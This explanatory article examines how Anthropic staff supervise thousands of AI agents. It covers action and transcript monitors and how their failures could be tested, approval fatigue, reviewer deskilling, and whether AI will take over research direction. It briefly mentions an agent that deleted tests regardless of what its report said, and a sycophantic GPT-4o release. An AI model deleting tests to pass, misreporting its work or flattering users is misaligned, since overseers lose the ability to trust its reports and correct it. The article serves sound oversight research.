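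The staff study describes human attention as the bottleneck. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person. Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that this figure exaggerates the problem because it counts a person going home for the night as a delay. But agents are also bad at signalling what is urgent, and one engineer compared them to a child who demands help with a juice box as insistently as another child with a bleeding finger.

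Staff have responded by managing the agents. This "meta-work", which includes writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output, rose from 10 to 22 percent of agent sessions. Staff have also automated some of it, for instance with an agent that sorts requests from other agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago. Hochstein reports that the researchers guess engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more conversation.

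### Supervising 30,000 agents

With about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform, Anthropic's staff mostly supervise the monitors rather than the agents. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, the monitors covered every agent action in August 2026. 凤凰网 describes two monitors. One checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Since Anthropic analysed over a billion agent decisions that month, it must have blocked more than 21,000. The other reads what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. The 50 or so it ranks highest go to people.

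Neither rate shows whether the supervision works. A monitor would block few actions if the agents behaved well, but also if it failed to detect bad behaviour. The ranking matters even more. Suppose that 20 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts each week show something serious, and people read only the top 50. They would see all 20 if the ranking put them in the top 50, but only about one every two years if it were no better than chance.

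Reading a random sample of the rest wouldn't settle the question, because even if 300 transcripts contained nothing serious, there could still be almost 1,000 serious ones a week. Planting known cases of bad behaviour would be a much better test, including of human reviewers. The Korean summary of Anthropic's metrics also says that outsiders would need detection rates for known misbehaviour and independent attempts to get past the monitors.

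When something goes wrong, people still do a different job from the monitors. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that, after Anthropic searched its records for more cases like its cybersecurity incidents, the same outside partner was found to have built all four tests involved. No person could have done that search by reading, but someone has to decide whether the partner's other tests are safe to run and who needs to hear about the tests that weren't safe.

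### Why reviewers stop noticing

People who supervise a usually reliable machine tend to trust it too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Repeated requests for permission make this worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users repeatedly asked to click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a study of how often 1,053 paid testers caught dangerous commands. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers, who didn't know what the study was about, caught 13.6 percent of these commands, compared with 89 percent for an automatic classifier. According to hyrax.dev, a software blog, people caught about 17 percent early in a session but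 about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

If the person and the classifier made independent mistakes, using both would catch 90.5 percent, only 1.5 points more than the classifier alone. Anthropic has made the classifier the default on several plans, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions.

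Anthropic sells the product, and testers may take less care with a stranger's project than engineers do with their own systems. A catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms, and a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. But these caveats don't easily explain the fall in the catch rate during a session, because the same kind of tester did worse as the number of requests grew.

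Real users approve 97 percent of permission requests, partly because most commands are safe, but they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. People evidently still exercise judgement when they have a real choice to make, so their time is better spent reviewing plans than individual commands.

A reviewer also needs skills that come from doing the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that today's agents weaken the skills that oversight depends on, while companies leave users to check the agents' work without adequate tools. Neely traces the concern about lost skills to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that better automation gives operators less practice for the moments when they are needed.

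Some of the clearest numbers on deskilling come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

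Nobody seems to have measured a similar loss among engineers who supervise agents, but some of them describe one. An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's June essay had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, an earlier study of the company's staff from the time of Claude Opus 4, found that some engineers were working less with colleagues and wondered whether they would automate themselves out of a job. It quotes an engineer who said that when output is so easy to produce, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something".

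Future reviewers may never get the practice they need. Junior staff fell from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's technical hires between early 2025 and 2026, and from 21 to 14 percent of its technical staff. Hochstein worries that if the whole industry does this, it will eventually run out of senior engineers. The number of juniors at Anthropic has probably still grown. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that the company tripled in size in a year, and if its technical staff tripled too, a fall from 21 to 14 percent would leave twice as many juniors as before. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) notes that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the framing of Anthropic's study and the motives behind it, because it appeared shortly before an expected share sale.

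### Keeping judgement real

Neely proposes asking for approval less often, keeping a short list of actions that software can never approve, and having a different system make a second check. For the bug-fixing agent, the list might include deleting customers' data and changing the tests. The engineer would then see a few requests a week and have reason to read each one.

Reviewing only a sample of changes can give engineers time to read carefully, but it works well only if something steers them towards the right cases. Suppose an engineer has ten hours a week to review 200 changes, four of which are bad. They could spend three minutes on each change, or half an hour on each of 20.

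| Method | Bad changes in what the engineer reads | Chance of catching each | Caught per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at all 200 | 4 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Read 20 at random | 0.4 | 60% | 0.24 |
| Read 20 that automatic checks pick out | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |

Carefully reading a random sample of changes works hardly better than glancing at every change. It works far better when automatic checks put half of the bad changes into the sample. A few of the 20 changes in the sample should still be chosen at random, because they are the engineer's only chance of finding a kind of fault that the checks never flag.

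Independent checks can catch some faults without anyone reading the agent's work. A rule that flags every deleted test, and that the agent can't control, would have caught the agent in Zhang's example, whatever it wrote in its report.

Whoever finds a fault also needs the authority to act on it. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but other people decided to release it. A company could instead let any named reviewer stop a release, and require anyone who overrules them to give a written reason. It would have to protect reviewers who are wrong, since reviewers who are punished for every false alarm will soon stop raising concerns.

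Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to counteract the loss of skill directly. Engineers could, for example, regularly diagnose an old incident without AI and compare their answer with the known cause. This takes time that a competitor might not spend, but the company would learn whether its reviewers could still find a fault when the monitors miss it.

### Will AI take over the direction as well?

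One view is that people will keep directing the work because AI's abilities are uneven. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026) that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable there. Fortune (2026) reports that he found no occupation in the US Labor Department's database in which Claude handles every task. The hiring managers in the staff study now look more for autonomy and judgement, and less for technical expertise.

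This evidence describes the present. An occupation can change a great deal before AI handles all of its tasks, and employers want judgement now because they can't yet get it from Claude. The other view is that they soon will. Claude already makes about 30 percent of the planning decisions in the Claude Code sessions, led 26 percent of Anthropic's research work in August, and has improved at choosing the next step in an investigation. Anthropic tracks this partly because of the risk that AI will come to decide the direction of research, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

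Commercial pressure also favors letting models set direction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share filing as a plan to close the loop on AI self-improvement, based on the claim that Anthropic will otherwise lose to rivals. A company with that plan has little reason to keep a person in charge of direction once a model makes better choices.

Anthropic argues that AI development would keep accelerating even if models never learned good judgement. If people spent nearly all their time setting direction and AI did the rest, each person would steer far more work than before. People would keep their role but give each decision less thought.

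A useful test would repeat the session study every year on the same kinds of task. If people's share of planning decisions fell while success rates held up, models would be taking over direction as they have taken over coding. The result would depend on the kind of decision, because setting a direction involves both predicting what will work and choosing what to aim for. When the engineer chose between slow fixes and missing features, a model with enough records might have predicted better which fault would lose more customers. Its prediction could not have settled whether the company should accept losing them, and a model would make that choice only if people at the company let it.
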